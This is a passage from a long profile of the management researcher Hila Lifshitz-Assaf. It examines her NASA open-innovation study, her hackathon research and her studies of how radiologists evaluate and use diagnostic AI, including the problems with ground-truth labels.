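# Hila Lifshitz-Assaf: from open innovation at NASA to generative AI at work

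## Career, posts and collaborators

Hila Lifshitz-Assaf is a professor of management at Warwick Business School in England and a visiting faculty member at Harvard University's Laboratory for Innovation Science. She studies how organisations produce new technology and scientific knowledge, and in particular what happens to experts when good answers start to come from outside their own group. Over the years she has studied this at NASA, where the answers came from members of the public working over the internet; in hospitals, where they came from diagnostic software; and among management consultants, where they came from GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

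Lifshitz-Assaf described her research question more broadly in a 2014 interview with Kulk for Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, published in *Berkman Community Newcomers*. She wanted to know how to organise for innovation in the digital era. She said that large companies and public bodies had led innovation since the Industrial Revolution, and that digital technology was changing where and how it happens. She gave much the same answer in *TIM-troduction* (Thomas, 2022), a short profile for the Academy of Management, the professional association of management scholars. By then her list of new ways to organise innovation included artificial intelligence, along with crowdsourcing, open source, hackathons and virtual reality.

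Her earlier papers use the name Lifshitz-Assaf, while her recent papers and her website use Hila Lifshitz. Warwick uses both, sometimes on the same page. *How companies should use generative AI*, an article she wrote for Warwick Business School, ends with a note on "Hila Lifshitz" and, a line later, an invitation to follow "Hila Lifshitz-Assaf" on Twitter. Her published biographies do not explain the change. Searching under either name alone will miss some of her work.

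### The concepts she works with

Open innovation means posting an organisation's problems publicly so that outsiders can solve them. A company or agency describes a technical problem on a web platform, often with a prize, and considers solutions from anyone. Lifshitz-Assaf told Kulk that open-source software was the first important example, since thousands of independent programmers there build products that sometimes beat those of the leading companies. Many management scholars use the term more loosely, to include licensing deals, joint ventures and most other exchanges of ideas between firms. In a CV from the end of her doctorate, Lifshitz-Assaf listed a paper in progress on the "contested meaning" of open innovation.

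A knowledge boundary is the line that a profession or organisation draws between people whose knowledge counts for a problem and everyone else. Degrees and job titles often mark the line, but it concerns whose ideas are considered. For example, an engineering group draws a knowledge boundary if it will read a proposal from another engineer but would discard the same proposal from a musician.

Professional identity is how people in a profession define their work and how it makes them who they are at work. It affects knowledge boundaries because research staff spend years learning to solve hard problems, and many come to see solving them as the point of the job. If anyone can supply the answer, a useful solution from a stranger also challenges that self-image. Kulk reported that Lifshitz-Assaf worried scientists and engineers might turn down good solutions for this reason.

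Her work repeatedly uses two research methods, field studies and field experiments. In a field study, researchers observe and interview people inside a working organisation over a long period, without random assignment. They can follow how people argue, resist and change their minds over months or years, but have no clean comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people at work to different conditions, such as with or without AI. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a difference in average results to the condition, though they may learn much less about why it arose.

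Lifshitz-Assaf made her name with field studies, and when Thomas asked for her most exciting contribution, she chose the one at NASA. She was also planning experiments early in her career. The CV in which she summarised her dissertation listed two field experiments in the design phase. The experiment that brought her wide attention outside management research, a trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants, came about a decade later.

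### From law to innovation research

Lifshitz-Assaf worked in the army, law and corporate strategy before she turned to research. According to her July 2021 CV (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), she served as a first lieutenant in the Israeli Defense Forces from 1994 to 1997 and trained officers to use new technologies. She then studied at Tel Aviv University from 1997 to 2001, earning a law degree and a bachelor's degree in management. After that she spent a year as a legal intern at the Israel Antitrust Authority, and she passed the Israeli bar exam in 2002.

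She left law for business strategy. From 2002 to 2003 she worked for Rotem Strategy, an Israeli consulting group, and from 2003 to 2005 she was a strategy consultant at Cellcom, then Israel's largest mobile phone company. From 2005 to 2007 she managed a group in the corporate strategy unit of Bank Hapoalim, a leading Israeli bank. She also studied for an MBA at Tel Aviv from 2004 to 2007 while working. The biography in Warwick Business School's *Hila Lifshitz-Assaf* says she spent seven years as a strategy consultant, but the dates in her CV add up to about five years of strategy work.

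At Cellcom she drew up plans for technologies that might undercut the company's business, such as telephone calls over the internet. At the bank she ran the process meant to produce innovation and researched whether it was effective. She had therefore seen from the inside how large organisations handle new methods before she studied one as an academic. Kulk attributed Lifshitz-Assaf's sense of how hard it is to change long-standing practices to this experience.

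Lifshitz-Assaf spent an exchange year at New York University's Stern School of Business (2007 to 2008), where she got her first experience of innovation research as an assistant to Zur Shapira on a project about cooperation among start-ups. She was then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School from 2008 to 2014. Michael Tushman chaired her dissertation committee, whose other members were Karim Lakhani and Michel Anteby. The dissertation, *Shifting Loci of Innovation*, grew out of a field study of about three years at NASA and later won several prizes.

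In 2014 she returned to Stern as an assistant professor of technology, operations and statistics, and became an associate professor in September 2020. Her teaching there moved from general management to digital strategy and what she called digitizing innovation. She also kept her ties to Harvard, where she was a faculty associate of the Berkman Center from 2014 to 2018 and a visiting scholar at the business school from 2019 to 2020. She has been affiliated with Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science since 2019.

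Lifshitz-Assaf most likely moved to Warwick during 2022, though her public biographies give neither an exact date nor a reason. Thomas still introduced her as a member of NYU Stern in 2022, but the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce placed her at Warwick in a report on two research awards of December 2022. She was still at Warwick in 2026, when Warwick Business School presented her research to prospective colleagues in *A snapshot for academics 2026* (2026).

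### Editorial and advisory work

According to Lifshitz-Assaf's 2021 CV, she sat on the editorial board of *Administrative Science Quarterly*, a leading journal of organisational research, from 2019 to 2022. She was due to become an associate editor of *Management Information Systems Quarterly*, a leading journal of information systems research, in 2022. These posts show that scholars in both fields take her work seriously. Her studies address the main interests of both journals' readers, namely how organisations work and what happens when people bring technology into them.

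She also represented two divisions of the Academy of Management, one for technology and innovation and one for communication and information systems. Between 2019 and 2021 she served on a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine that examined inducement prizes, which a sponsor announces in advance for whoever solves a stated problem. Such prizes are a common tool of open innovation, so the committee's policy work was close to the subject of her dissertation.

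She also continues to work with companies, offering keynote lectures, workshops, management mentoring, and consulting on digital strategy and AI through her website, Hdiginnovation. This is common among business school professors, but it means that she advises the same kinds of organisation that she studies, and that when she urges managers to experiment with AI, she is speaking to possible clients.

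### The Harvard laboratory and the Warwick network

Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science grew out of the NASA Tournament Lab, which opened in 2009 under Lakhani's leadership at the university's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, according to the laboratory's *History & Evolution* (2025). The Tournament Lab designed and ran competitions to bring NASA and other federal agencies good solutions quickly and at low cost. It became the Crowd Innovation Lab in 2012, and in 2017 Harvard established the Laboratory for Innovation Science as a university-wide research programme. Its researchers worked on crowdsourcing, open innovation, data science, AI and the "science of science", the study of how research proceeds.

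In 2022 the laboratory joined Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, since renamed the HBS AI Institute, and it now focuses on how firms use AI and organise themselves around it. Harvard Business School describes Karim R. Lakhani as the laboratory's founder and co-director and as a pioneer of field experiments on innovation. Lane, an assistant professor at the business school who runs such experiments with NASA, start-up accelerators and others, is also a faculty co-director.

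While Lifshitz-Assaf was writing her dissertation about how NASA's scientists and engineers received open innovation, a member of her committee was running open contests for NASA. The connection may well have helped her get access to the agency. It is also some reason to look closely at how she writes about the staff who rejected the method. The laboratory moved from crowds towards AI over roughly the same years as she did, so her change of subject was part of a wider shift among the people around her.

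At Warwick she leads the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Network, which predates her arrival. Warwick Business School says its Information Systems Management group set up the network in 2018. The first academic director was Panos Constantinides, who opened and closed the launch programme, according to the school's *Relive the launch of the AI Innovation Network*. Early members included the UK Cabinet Office, the National Health Service and the energy and utilities consultancy Enzen. In its launch announcement, the school set very ambitious goals for the network: sustainable cities, secure financial systems, supplies of energy, water and food, and better medical diagnosis.

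Warwick Business School's AI Innovation Network now has a narrower aim, much closer to Lifshitz-Assaf's own question. It connects academics from different fields with industry research to understand how people and machines together change knowledge work and the production of innovation. It lists social scientists, computer scientists and medical scientists among its participants, along with corporate and technology partners. Current topics include healthcare, the creative industries, sustainability, ethics and law, where members work with law firms on using machine learning to help resolve disputes. The network's work on finance led to a separate, larger unit with outside funding, the Gillmore Centre for Financial Technology.

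The network holds events and supports joint projects. More than 120 academics came to a conference on "AI in the Wild", meaning AI in real workplaces rather than laboratory tests. Warwick Business School reported that one speaker presented research on doctors who use AI to diagnose strokes, and another discussed AI for strategic decisions in companies. Lifshitz-Assaf told the school that this was "a moment of hype" and that researchers needed to work out what was truly new. Most Warwick pages list her as the network's director, but her author page at the business magazine *Fortune* lists her as co-director.

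### Teachers, colleagues and students

Tushman and Lakhani taught Lifshitz-Assaf and soon became her co-authors. Tushman is a professor of organisational behaviour at Harvard Business School who studies how established companies cope with technological change. Lakhani works in the school's technology and operations group and studies open-source communities and innovation contests. The three published an article on open innovation and the design of organisations in 2012, and a handbook chapter on which tasks a firm should keep in-house in 2013. In 2018 they wrote an article about NASA for managers in *Harvard Business Review*. Anteby, the third member of her committee, is not a co-author of any publication that Lifshitz-Assaf listed in 2021.

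Lifshitz-Assaf and her peer Zoe Szajnfarber, a systems engineering scholar at George Washington University, studied a question that the NASA work leaves open, whether outsiders can help only with small, self-contained problems. In one joint paper, they proposed a way to divide the design of a complex system so that experts and a crowd could both contribute. In another, written with Lakhani, they set out to test the assumption that complex problems are for experts only. Lifshitz-Assaf was also one of the lead investigators on a $1 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for research on the same theme from 2015 to 2021.

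Lifshitz-Assaf's main collaborators in her first studies of AI at work came from New York University. Natalia Levina, a professor at Stern, was a senior colleague. Sarah Lebovitz was a doctoral student whom Lifshitz-Assaf helped advise, and she became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in 2020. The three wrote the papers on radiologists and diagnostic AI with Lebovitz as first author, so accounts that describe this research simply as Lifshitz-Assaf's leave out its first author. Lebovitz also studied hackathons, short events at which teams try to build something new in a few days, with Lifshitz-Assaf and Lior Zalmanson.

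Lifshitz-Assaf's less familiar co-authors include the computer scientists Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and Dafna Shahaf of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. With them she worked on software that searches for analogies between distant fields, so that an inventor stuck on one problem can borrow an idea from another. One of their papers, on combining crowds and AI to find such analogies, came out in 2019, well before ChatGPT. She has therefore helped to develop AI tools for innovation as well as observing people who use them.

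The 2023 consultant experiment had a larger team from several institutions, with Boston Consulting Group as the partner company. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, was the first author. Lifshitz-Assaf's peers on the project also included Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, who studies innovation and entrepreneurship and writes about AI for a general audience, and Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management, who has long studied how new technology changes work inside organisations. Kellogg is the closest to Lifshitz-Assaf in method because she mostly does field studies. Lakhani was again a co-author.

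Steven Randazzo, who also worked on the experiment, is described by Warwick Business School as a doctoral student there and Lifshitz-Assaf's research partner. They were collaborating before the public excitement about generative AI. In 2021, Lifshitz-Assaf listed among her research in progress a project with Randazzo on how large companies take AI from first trials into general use. Data collection was just beginning.

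## NASA: when outsiders solve the experts' problems

In 2009 a part of NASA began posting its research problems online for anyone to solve, and Lifshitz-Assaf spent about three years observing how its scientists and engineers responded. Most of them worked in Houston for the Space Life Sciences Directorate, which tries to protect astronauts from radiation, bone loss and the other health risks of spaceflight. In *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) asked why some of them used the outsiders' solutions while close colleagues, often in the same laboratory, would not.

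### Fourteen problems for anyone to solve

Money was one reason for the experiment. Keeton, Richard and Davis (2017), in *Strategic Innovation at NASA*, recount that the directorate lost 45% of its research and technology budget in 2005, and that by 2007 its leaders had decided to look for outside partners. The leaders heard about open innovation through executive education and then agreed with their lead scientists to try it for a year alongside the usual methods.

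NASA used three web platforms: InnoCentive, Yet2.com and Topcoder. InnoCentive began at the drug company Eli Lilly as a way round research bottlenecks, according to *Ideometrics*. Its solvers send in written reports. The organisation that posted the problem can read them all for free but has to pay the prize to own the winning idea, as *Understanding Fear of Opportunism in Global Prize-Based Science Contests* explains. Yet2.com focuses on technology more generally. Topcoder, which came to the directorate through a Harvard research project, focuses on software. NASA staff wrote the problems, set the criteria and judged the entries.

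Eleven research units contributed 14 problems, which she describes as their most important for that year. Prizes ranged from $15,000 to $30,000. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on the problems and submitted over 300 solutions. NASA's staff decided that outsiders had fully solved three problems: forecasting solar storms, designing a compact exercise machine and finding an algorithm for packing medical kits. They counted six more as partly solved, including a laundry system for weightless conditions and packaging that keeps food fresh. The other five remained unsolved, including protection against radiation and a way to tell Martian life from life carried there from Earth. NASA got no full solutions to the six problems it posted only on Yet2.com.

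About 100 NASA professionals worked on the same 14 problems with their usual contractors and made no major advance on any of them. A normal project took three to five years, though, so nobody would have expected results within one year. NASA's name probably also helped the open contests, as Lifshitz-Assaf conceded in a talk on the study, *From problem solvers to solution seekers*.

### The solar-storm forecast

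The experiment's best-known success was in forecasting solar storms, bursts of energetic particles from the Sun that can harm astronauts and damage electronics. In December 2009 NASA offered $30,000 on InnoCentive for a method that could forecast them 4 to 24 hours ahead. According to NASA's own summary, *Success Story*, mission planners particularly wanted forecasts of "all-clear" periods, when a storm is unlikely. Lifshitz-Assaf reports that the best algorithms of the time gave one or two hours' notice and were right about half the time.

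Bruce Cragin, a retired radio-frequency engineer from Lempster, New Hampshire, won the prize. He used data from radio equipment on the ground instead of the satellite data that specialists normally relied on, and his algorithm forecast storms eight hours ahead with 75% accuracy. When NASA's solar specialists tested it, they got 80% to 85%. "This has spun up so fast here," said the head of the unit that had been working on the problem. The White House and the press also took notice.

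Accounts of the case differ. NASA credits Cragin with a 24-hour forecast window, not eight hours. Lifshitz-Assaf counts 11 entries, while Federal News Network's *Crowdsourcing Solar Flare Predicition* (2010) counted five, from 579 people who considered the challenge. She also writes that the result beat expectations by an order of magnitude, but eight hours is within the range NASA had asked for. She gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because storms are rare and a forecaster who predicts "no storm" every day will usually be right. Federal News Network was more cautious, writing that the algorithm "may be a first step". Even so, an outsider had beaten the specialists with a kind of data they were not using.

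At least one other winner was closer to the field. Alex Altshuler, who won the full prize for the exercise machine, came from outside NASA, but SpaceNews reported that he was a mechanical engineer, so that type of problem was hardly new to him.

### How she studied the staff

Lifshitz-Assaf collected data on 98 research staff in 28 units. For two years she spent about one week every two months at the Johnson Space Center, where she sat in on meetings and followed people through their working day. Between visits she joined meetings remotely. She took about 1,000 pages of field notes. She also conducted 104 interviews, including 87 formal interviews with 70 people, and interviewed the most important people several times.

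She also gathered 94 project documents, 25 presentations and about 150 internal emails, which changed her findings. At first she thought many people were adopting open innovation, because they praised it and took part in it. She then traced what knowledge had gone into and out of each project between 2010 and 2012, and found that some of these people had used nothing the outsiders sent.

She first compared the open process with the traditional one. She then coded each argument about open innovation and found that most were really about the role of the research staff. Finally, she grouped people by what they had done and looked for other differences between the groups.

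The European Group for Organizational Studies gave Lifshitz-Assaf's dissertation on the NASA work its Grigor McClelland Award in 2015. According to her 2021 CV, she was also the first winner of *Administrative Science Quarterly*'s award for the best paper based on a dissertation, in 2019. A division of the Academy of Management chose the same article as its best published paper that year.

### From problem solvers to solution seekers

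Resistance began at a workshop after the first round, when managers asked the laboratories for their next set of problems. The innovation lead recalled people replying, "You want me to tell you what I can't solve?" A leading scientist called the proposal "quite a slap in the face". In private meetings afterwards, staff mostly complained about procurement and legal issues. Managers fixed these quickly, but the resistance continued.

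Lifshitz-Assaf concluded that open innovation threatened the staff's professional identity. They saw themselves as problem solvers who had to find the answer themselves. Their stories about past successes always had a solver as the hero, and many wore T-shirts with the words "I am an innovator". Collaborations and contracts had never threatened this identity, because the staff chose their partners and still saw themselves as solvers. In a public challenge, they only wrote the question and evaluated the answers. One scientist described asking strangers for the solution as "like cheating".

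Some of his colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the same results. They argued that they should define themselves by why they did research rather than how. In one meeting a senior scientist lost patience with the debate and told the others, "You are the solution seeker!" Many colleagues took up the name. A solution seeker looks for answers anywhere, and the skill lies in framing the problem, judging the answers and fitting them into the project.

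Lifshitz-Assaf sorted the staff into four groups by what they did over the next two years. She uses "perforating" to mean making holes in a knowledge boundary while leaving the rest intact. The remaining quarter of the staff, roughly, had little to do with the experiment.

| Response | Share of staff | Their own problems and data | Outsiders' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dismantling | 13% | Opened as much as possible | Tested and used them |
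| Perforating | 30% | Opened important projects at chosen stages | Tested and used them |
| Feigned perforating | 22% | Opened only minor projects | Accepted them, then ignored them |
| Fencing | 11% | Kept everything inside | Refused them |

Dismantling a boundary took a lot of everyday work. Staff who opened their data had to make it understandable to strangers and deal with medical privacy. One group replaced its internal documents with a wiki that people outside NASA could read. Engineers who made their software open source ran into a rule that required them to document exactly what they would do before they could proceed. They also needed new legal and procurement procedures to accept code from people who might be anonymous. Some staff left their laboratories to set up a unit called "open NASA". People in this group also organised the first international Space Apps hackathon, which drew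 more than 2,000 participants.

Staff who perforated their boundaries mostly changed the order of their work. They posted a problem to outsiders first and began an internal project only if nobody outside had an answer, so several important projects never started in-house. They tested outside ideas the same way they tested their own. For example, NASA's food laboratory tested a flexible graphite packaging material that a solver had sent from Europe.

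By 2012 staff were also telling a new kind of hero story. Astronauts on the space station urgently needed a medical device, and the engineer responsible spent her weekend searching online. She found a physician on YouTube who had built one in his garage, tested the device, and judged it suitable for the station.

Feigned perforating was much harder to spot. When Lifshitz-Assaf asked one lead scientist about a solution his laboratory had received, he could not remember where he had put it. In another laboratory, staff had never heard of the open contests their own leaders were taking part in. The fencers objected openly. One of them replied to everyone on the open innovation email list, calling the messages spam and demanding to be removed.

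Earlier research on professions had led her to expect resistance, because professions gain their standing by controlling which problems belong to them. Instead, more people dismantled their boundaries (43%) than protected them (33%). But she categorised people by whether they used outside knowledge, and did not measure whether NASA's research improved as a result. Her labels also favour the adopters, even though five of the 14 problems had come back unsolved and a scientist could reasonably doubt that the solar success would be repeated in another field.

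### Advice to managers

In *A Study of NASA Scientists Shows How to Overcome Barriers to Open Innovation*, Lifshitz-Assaf, Tushman and Lakhani (2018) used the findings to advise managers. They recommended keeping staff focused on the larger purpose, which at NASA meant getting to Mars, and presenting open innovation as a faster way to achieve it. They also recommended celebrating people who find solutions elsewhere and giving them resources. They said companies that pay only for patents or publications should also offer financial recognition for solution seeking. Because no single process suits every problem, they advised managers to encourage research staff to experiment with how they work.

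The advice about rewards goes beyond the evidence. Lifshitz-Assaf wrote in the journal article that the systems for incentives, credit and awards did not change during the study. The staff who became solution seekers therefore did so without new rewards, and nobody knows whether such rewards would have persuaded the rest.

### Did the change of identity come first?

She makes the strong causal claim that only staff who changed their professional identity truly adopted open innovation. But she studied a single agency, and its staff were not randomly assigned to groups. Adopting the method could also have changed how staff saw themselves. They might have tried it, found that it worked and only then started to call themselves solution seekers.

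She partly addresses this by checking whether age, gender, profession, education, tenure, rank, research unit, or patents and publications explained who adopted the method. None did, and neither did success in finding solutions on the platforms, which counts against the simplest version of the reverse story. But with only 98 people, she could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The one difference that stood out was that people who had moved sideways between projects, units and disciplines were more likely to dismantle their boundaries. Lifshitz-Assaf suggests that they were less attached to any one way of working because they had already changed theirs several times. This is plausible, but they may also know more about other fields and have wider contacts. Either could make outside ideas easier to use, regardless of how they see themselves.

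A harder problem is that she judged identity and behaviour from the same people, and partly from the same conversations. A scientist who stops working on a problem and starts looking for outside answers is already acting as a solution seeker, so identity and behaviour will tend to match almost by definition.

Her description of the order of events has also become firmer over time. Lifshitz-Assaf (2013) summarised an early draft as showing a "co-evolving relationship" between identity and boundaries, and the abstract of her dissertation, *Shifting Loci of Innovation* (2014), also describes the new process and the new identity as co-evolving. In the 2018 article she calls the change of identity "the driving force" behind the different reactions, although a few pages earlier she describes the two processes as "mutually reinforcing". She also reports that the experiment's quick success led many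 staff to question their identity. The earlier wording fits this evidence better, because the success unsettled some people first, and their new habits and self-image probably then strengthened each other.

The directorate's own innovation staff emphasised a more practical obstacle. Keeton and colleagues report that technical experts wanted education, training and a guide before they could fully adopt the new methods. The directorate built the Solution Mechanism Guide, launched in 2015, to help staff choose between public challenges, grants, partnerships and other routes. In an early trial with 60 people, 58% said that much of the information was new to them, and 62% thought they would probably use the tool at work. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain part of the hesitation, but probably not all of it, because managers had already removed practical obstacles once without ending the resistance.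 The 62% figure also measures intentions, which are a weak guide to what people later do.

Henry Chesbrough, who introduced the term "open innovation", cites the NASA study in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Twenty Years of Open Innovation* as evidence that the biggest barriers lie inside organisations. He endorses her diagnosis but does not test it again. He also recommends rotating staff between departments, which fits her finding about sideways moves.

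### Rewriting problems for outsiders

Organizations that seek solutions from outsiders have to frame their problems well. In ordinary research the same people frame a problem and solve it, often at the same time, so it is hard to study the framing alone. Open innovation separates the two jobs. Lifshitz-Assaf reported in 2013 that the NASA problems that staff had reformulated for people in other disciplines got more successful solutions. Staff called reformulating problems the most important capability they had gained. But 14 problems are too few to tell whether the reformulation helped or whether staff had reformulated the easier problems.

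She developed the idea with Szajnfarber and Tushman in a paper on "translating, decontextualizing and recontextualizing" problems. Roughly, staff restate a problem without its specialist context so that outsiders can recognise it, and later adapt the answer to that context. In July 2021 Lifshitz-Assaf listed the paper as still under review at the *Strategic Management Journal*, which had invited a third revision.

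Lifshitz-Assaf and Szajnfarber shared a National Science Foundation grant to extend open innovation to complex engineered systems. These are harder cases because their parts depend on each other, so an outsider's clever component may not fit the rest of the design. The grant came from a scheme for highly interdisciplinary research, according to George Washington University's *Dr. Szajnfarber receives four-year $999K INSPIRE grant from NSF* (2015). The two also planned to consider how experts could organise their existing processes around open innovation, according to NYU Stern's *National Science Foundation Grant Awarded to Professor Hila Lifshitz-Assaf to Support Research*.

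Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Szajnfarber's university worked with NASA to test the effect of problem wording directly, through contests about Astrobee, a robot that flies inside the space station. *Linking solver characteristics, solving processes and solution attributes* explains that the researchers varied the problem statement but otherwise ran the contests in the usual way on Freelancer.com, a large freelancing website. Unlike the original 14 problems, this kind of field experiment can show how wording affects who takes part and how good their designs are. It cannot settle the argument about identity, because the researchers studied the solvers and not the NASA staff who would have to use their work.

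## Hackathons and hospitals: the turn to AI before ChatGPT

Lifshitz-Assaf was working on AI several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Her 2021 CV lists a 2018 conference paper on software that finds analogies for designers. In late 2018, she and two colleagues began studying radiologists who were starting to use AI.

### Searching for analogies

NASA's staff had learned to reword their problems for outsiders. In *Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI* (2019), Kittur, Yu and colleagues used a similar step to search for analogies, and divided the work between online crowds and software. Engineers once used an analogy with origami to fit a large solar array into a narrow rocket. But people rarely find such analogies on their own, because they tend to look for things that resemble the problem in front of them.

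The researchers described each product by its purpose and its mechanism, or how it worked. Crowd workers marked the words in product descriptions that explained the purpose and those that explained the mechanism. The team then trained a neural network on these labels to process new descriptions. To find an analogy, the software searched for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism.

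In the main test, participants redesigned a phone case that doubles as a backup battery. Some saw products the system had found, such as a suit that generates power from the wearer's movements. Others saw random products or the results of an ordinary text search, which were mostly other phone cases and chargers. The first group produced about twice as many good ideas, as rated by judges who did not know what each person had seen. In a smaller case study, a version for research papers found a mechanical engineer twice as many useful papers as a standard method did.

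These were ideas on paper, and people still had to choose among the software's suggestions and adapt them. Spice (2019), in *Scaling Up Search for Analogies Could Be Key to Innovation*, reported Lifshitz-Assaf's view that great advances were possible if the search could cover millions of patents and the ideas already submitted to platforms such as InnoCentive. The original paper credited her only with helping to write it, but Kittur, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Correction for "Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI"*, added research design, data analysis and other work to her contributions.

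### Innovation in a few days

The hackathon study was about speed rather than AI. In *Minimal and Adaptive Coordination* (2018), Lifshitz-Assaf, Lebovitz and Zalmanson asked how teams can develop a new product in a couple of days when the process usually takes weeks or months. The *Academy of Management Journal* published the final version in June 2021. According to Stover's account for the University of Virginia, the researchers followed 13 health-technology projects. The teams were building assistive devices, and success meant finishing with a working product.

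Teams that squeezed standard innovation practices into the short time failed, according to NYU Stern's *Minimal and Adaptive Coordination*. The alternative in the title is to coordinate only lightly and adjust along the way. Nextgov's *What makes hackathons work* (2021) presented the research to government readers as the opposite of how public agencies usually develop software. But the research covered only 13 projects, without random assignment, so stronger teams may simply have needed less planning.

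### Five AI tools that looked accurate

Lifshitz-Assaf's main work on AI before ChatGPT was in the radiology department of a large US teaching hospital, which the researchers call Urbanside. In 2019 the hospital was deciding which AI tools to adopt. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers, most of them also practising radiologists, for 11 months as they evaluated five of the tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, conducted 22 formal interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

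The managers began with the AUC, or "area under the curve", a score that measures how well a tool separates two groups of cases, such as patients with and without a disease. A score of 1.0 means the tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Radiologists had used the AUC for decades to judge new equipment, so they readily trusted it.

But somebody first has to decide which cases count as diseased. These decisions become the ground truth, the labels developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. In medical AI the ground truth is often a doctor's opinion, although, as Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) point out in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, the phrase suggests objective evidence in everyday use. The AUC therefore measures what Warwick Business School calls AI designers' "performance on their own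 terms".

The managers liked the published scores and ran pilot studies with labels from Urbanside's own experts.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Labels in Urbanside's pilot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Drawn by one of four experts, then revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist | Explored further |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Explored further |
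| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists | Explored further |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist | Unclear |

All five tools disappointed in the pilots. When the managers projected the brain tool's output on a screen, one called it "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues report mainly such reactions rather than scores, so readers cannot tell how far each tool fell short.

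### What the labels left out

The managers first suspected the tools, then began to doubt the labels. They put one of their own brain tumour outlines on the screen and found that they would each have drawn it differently. Several accepted standards for outlining tumours give different results. Judging bone age was no easier. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," said one manager, who wondered whether her colleagues' opinions were a sound basis for training or testing a machine.

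If the labels are opinions, a high score shows only that the tool's answers match those of the people who wrote the labels. A tool will score higher for repeating their mistakes than for correcting them.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is an expert's stated conclusion, such as "this spot is malignant". Know-how is the practice the expert uses to reach it. Radiologists compare new images with old ones, order other scans, read the patient's history and consult colleagues. They know their conclusions can be wrong, so they judge each other largely by whether they followed good practice. The tools learned from images and labels, which left out most of this practice. The breast ultrasound tool, for instance, used two cropped images and none of the clinical details that doctors considered important.

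Developers also left out know-how when they compared people with machines. In the study behind the mammogram tool, radiologists did not look at patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted them to work from the same material as the software. In their ordinary work, radiologists consider it malpractice to skip those images. Working without them could easily make the experts look worse than they are.

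The argument about expert opinion is strongest for the brain, bone age and chest tools. According to the paper's summary, qualified experts provided the labels for all five tools, but its table shows that the developers of the two breast tools used biopsy or pathology results for at least some cases. Urbanside's pilots relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement, which is weaker evidence than those results. When a breast tool disagreed with that radiologist, the radiologist may have been wrong, and one manager said this had happened often with mammograms.

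The managers still saw value in some tools with doubtful labels. They continued with the brain tool partly because their existing way of measuring tumours was "horrible". They accepted some errors from the chest tool because it only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. They could not identify a benefit from the breast tools that justified the risk, and the ultrasound tool also took extra time because doctors had to draw boxes around each lesion.

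Lebovitz and colleagues recommend that human experts make the final decision where medical knowledge is very uncertain. In other areas, they want developers to train and test tools on measures closer to how experts work. They also warn against rushed adoption, citing the hackathon study on the growing pressure for speed and the hurried use of AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to SDA Bocconi, the Italian business school, the research on AI for critical decisions won best paper awards from *MIS Quarterly* and the Association for Information Systems, and a 2023 award for service innovation from ISSIP.

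### When the radiologist and the AI disagree

Once a tool is chosen, doctors still have to decide what to do with each result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied this at the same hospital. They observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses, made with and without AI. The radiologists worked in three departments, where they used AI to look for lung and breast cancer and to assess the bone age of children with delayed growth.

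In each department, the radiologist made a judgement first and then looked at the AI's result. The two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed. For bone age they roughly agreed about a third of the time; the paper gives no exact rates for lung and breast cancer. The cancer tools sometimes failed to mark an area that had worried the radiologist, but more often they marked extra areas. The bone age tool gave answers such as "6 years 4 months", while the radiologists compared each X-ray with a textbook that had one picture per year of age. Some of the disagreement over bone age may have come from the tool's finer scale.

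The radiologists could not find out why an AI tool disagreed with them. The authors call this opacity, the user's inability to see why a tool gave its answer. The mammogram tool marked a shape on the image but gave no reasons. "I have no idea what it's thinking," one radiologist complained. A second opinion normally reduces uncertainty, but the tools' results at first increased it.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. They did so through what the paper calls AI interrogation practices, checking a result against their own knowledge and evidence until they could accept or reject it.

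A CT scan of the lungs consists of hundreds of thin cross-sections. Nodules, small growths that may be cancer, appear as white circles, but so do healthy blood vessels. Radiologists tell them apart by scrolling through neighbouring images, because a vessel continues from one image to the next while a nodule suddenly disappears. They can also change the contrast and look at scans from earlier years. In one case, a radiologist, Dr. T, finished this search and then opened the results from the AI tool, which had circled three areas he had not flagged. He re-examined each one on the scan, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The researchers could not tell whether his patient was better off as a result.

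Dr. D, who assessed bone age, had much less to work with. She estimated one child's bone age as between 8 and 9, but the tool's answer was close to 10. She looked at the X-ray and the textbook again to work out why, learned nothing new, and kept her original answer.

### Why only the lung department used the results

The radiologists in all three departments had similar attitudes to AI, and senior and junior staff used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues therefore suggest three practical reasons for the difference:

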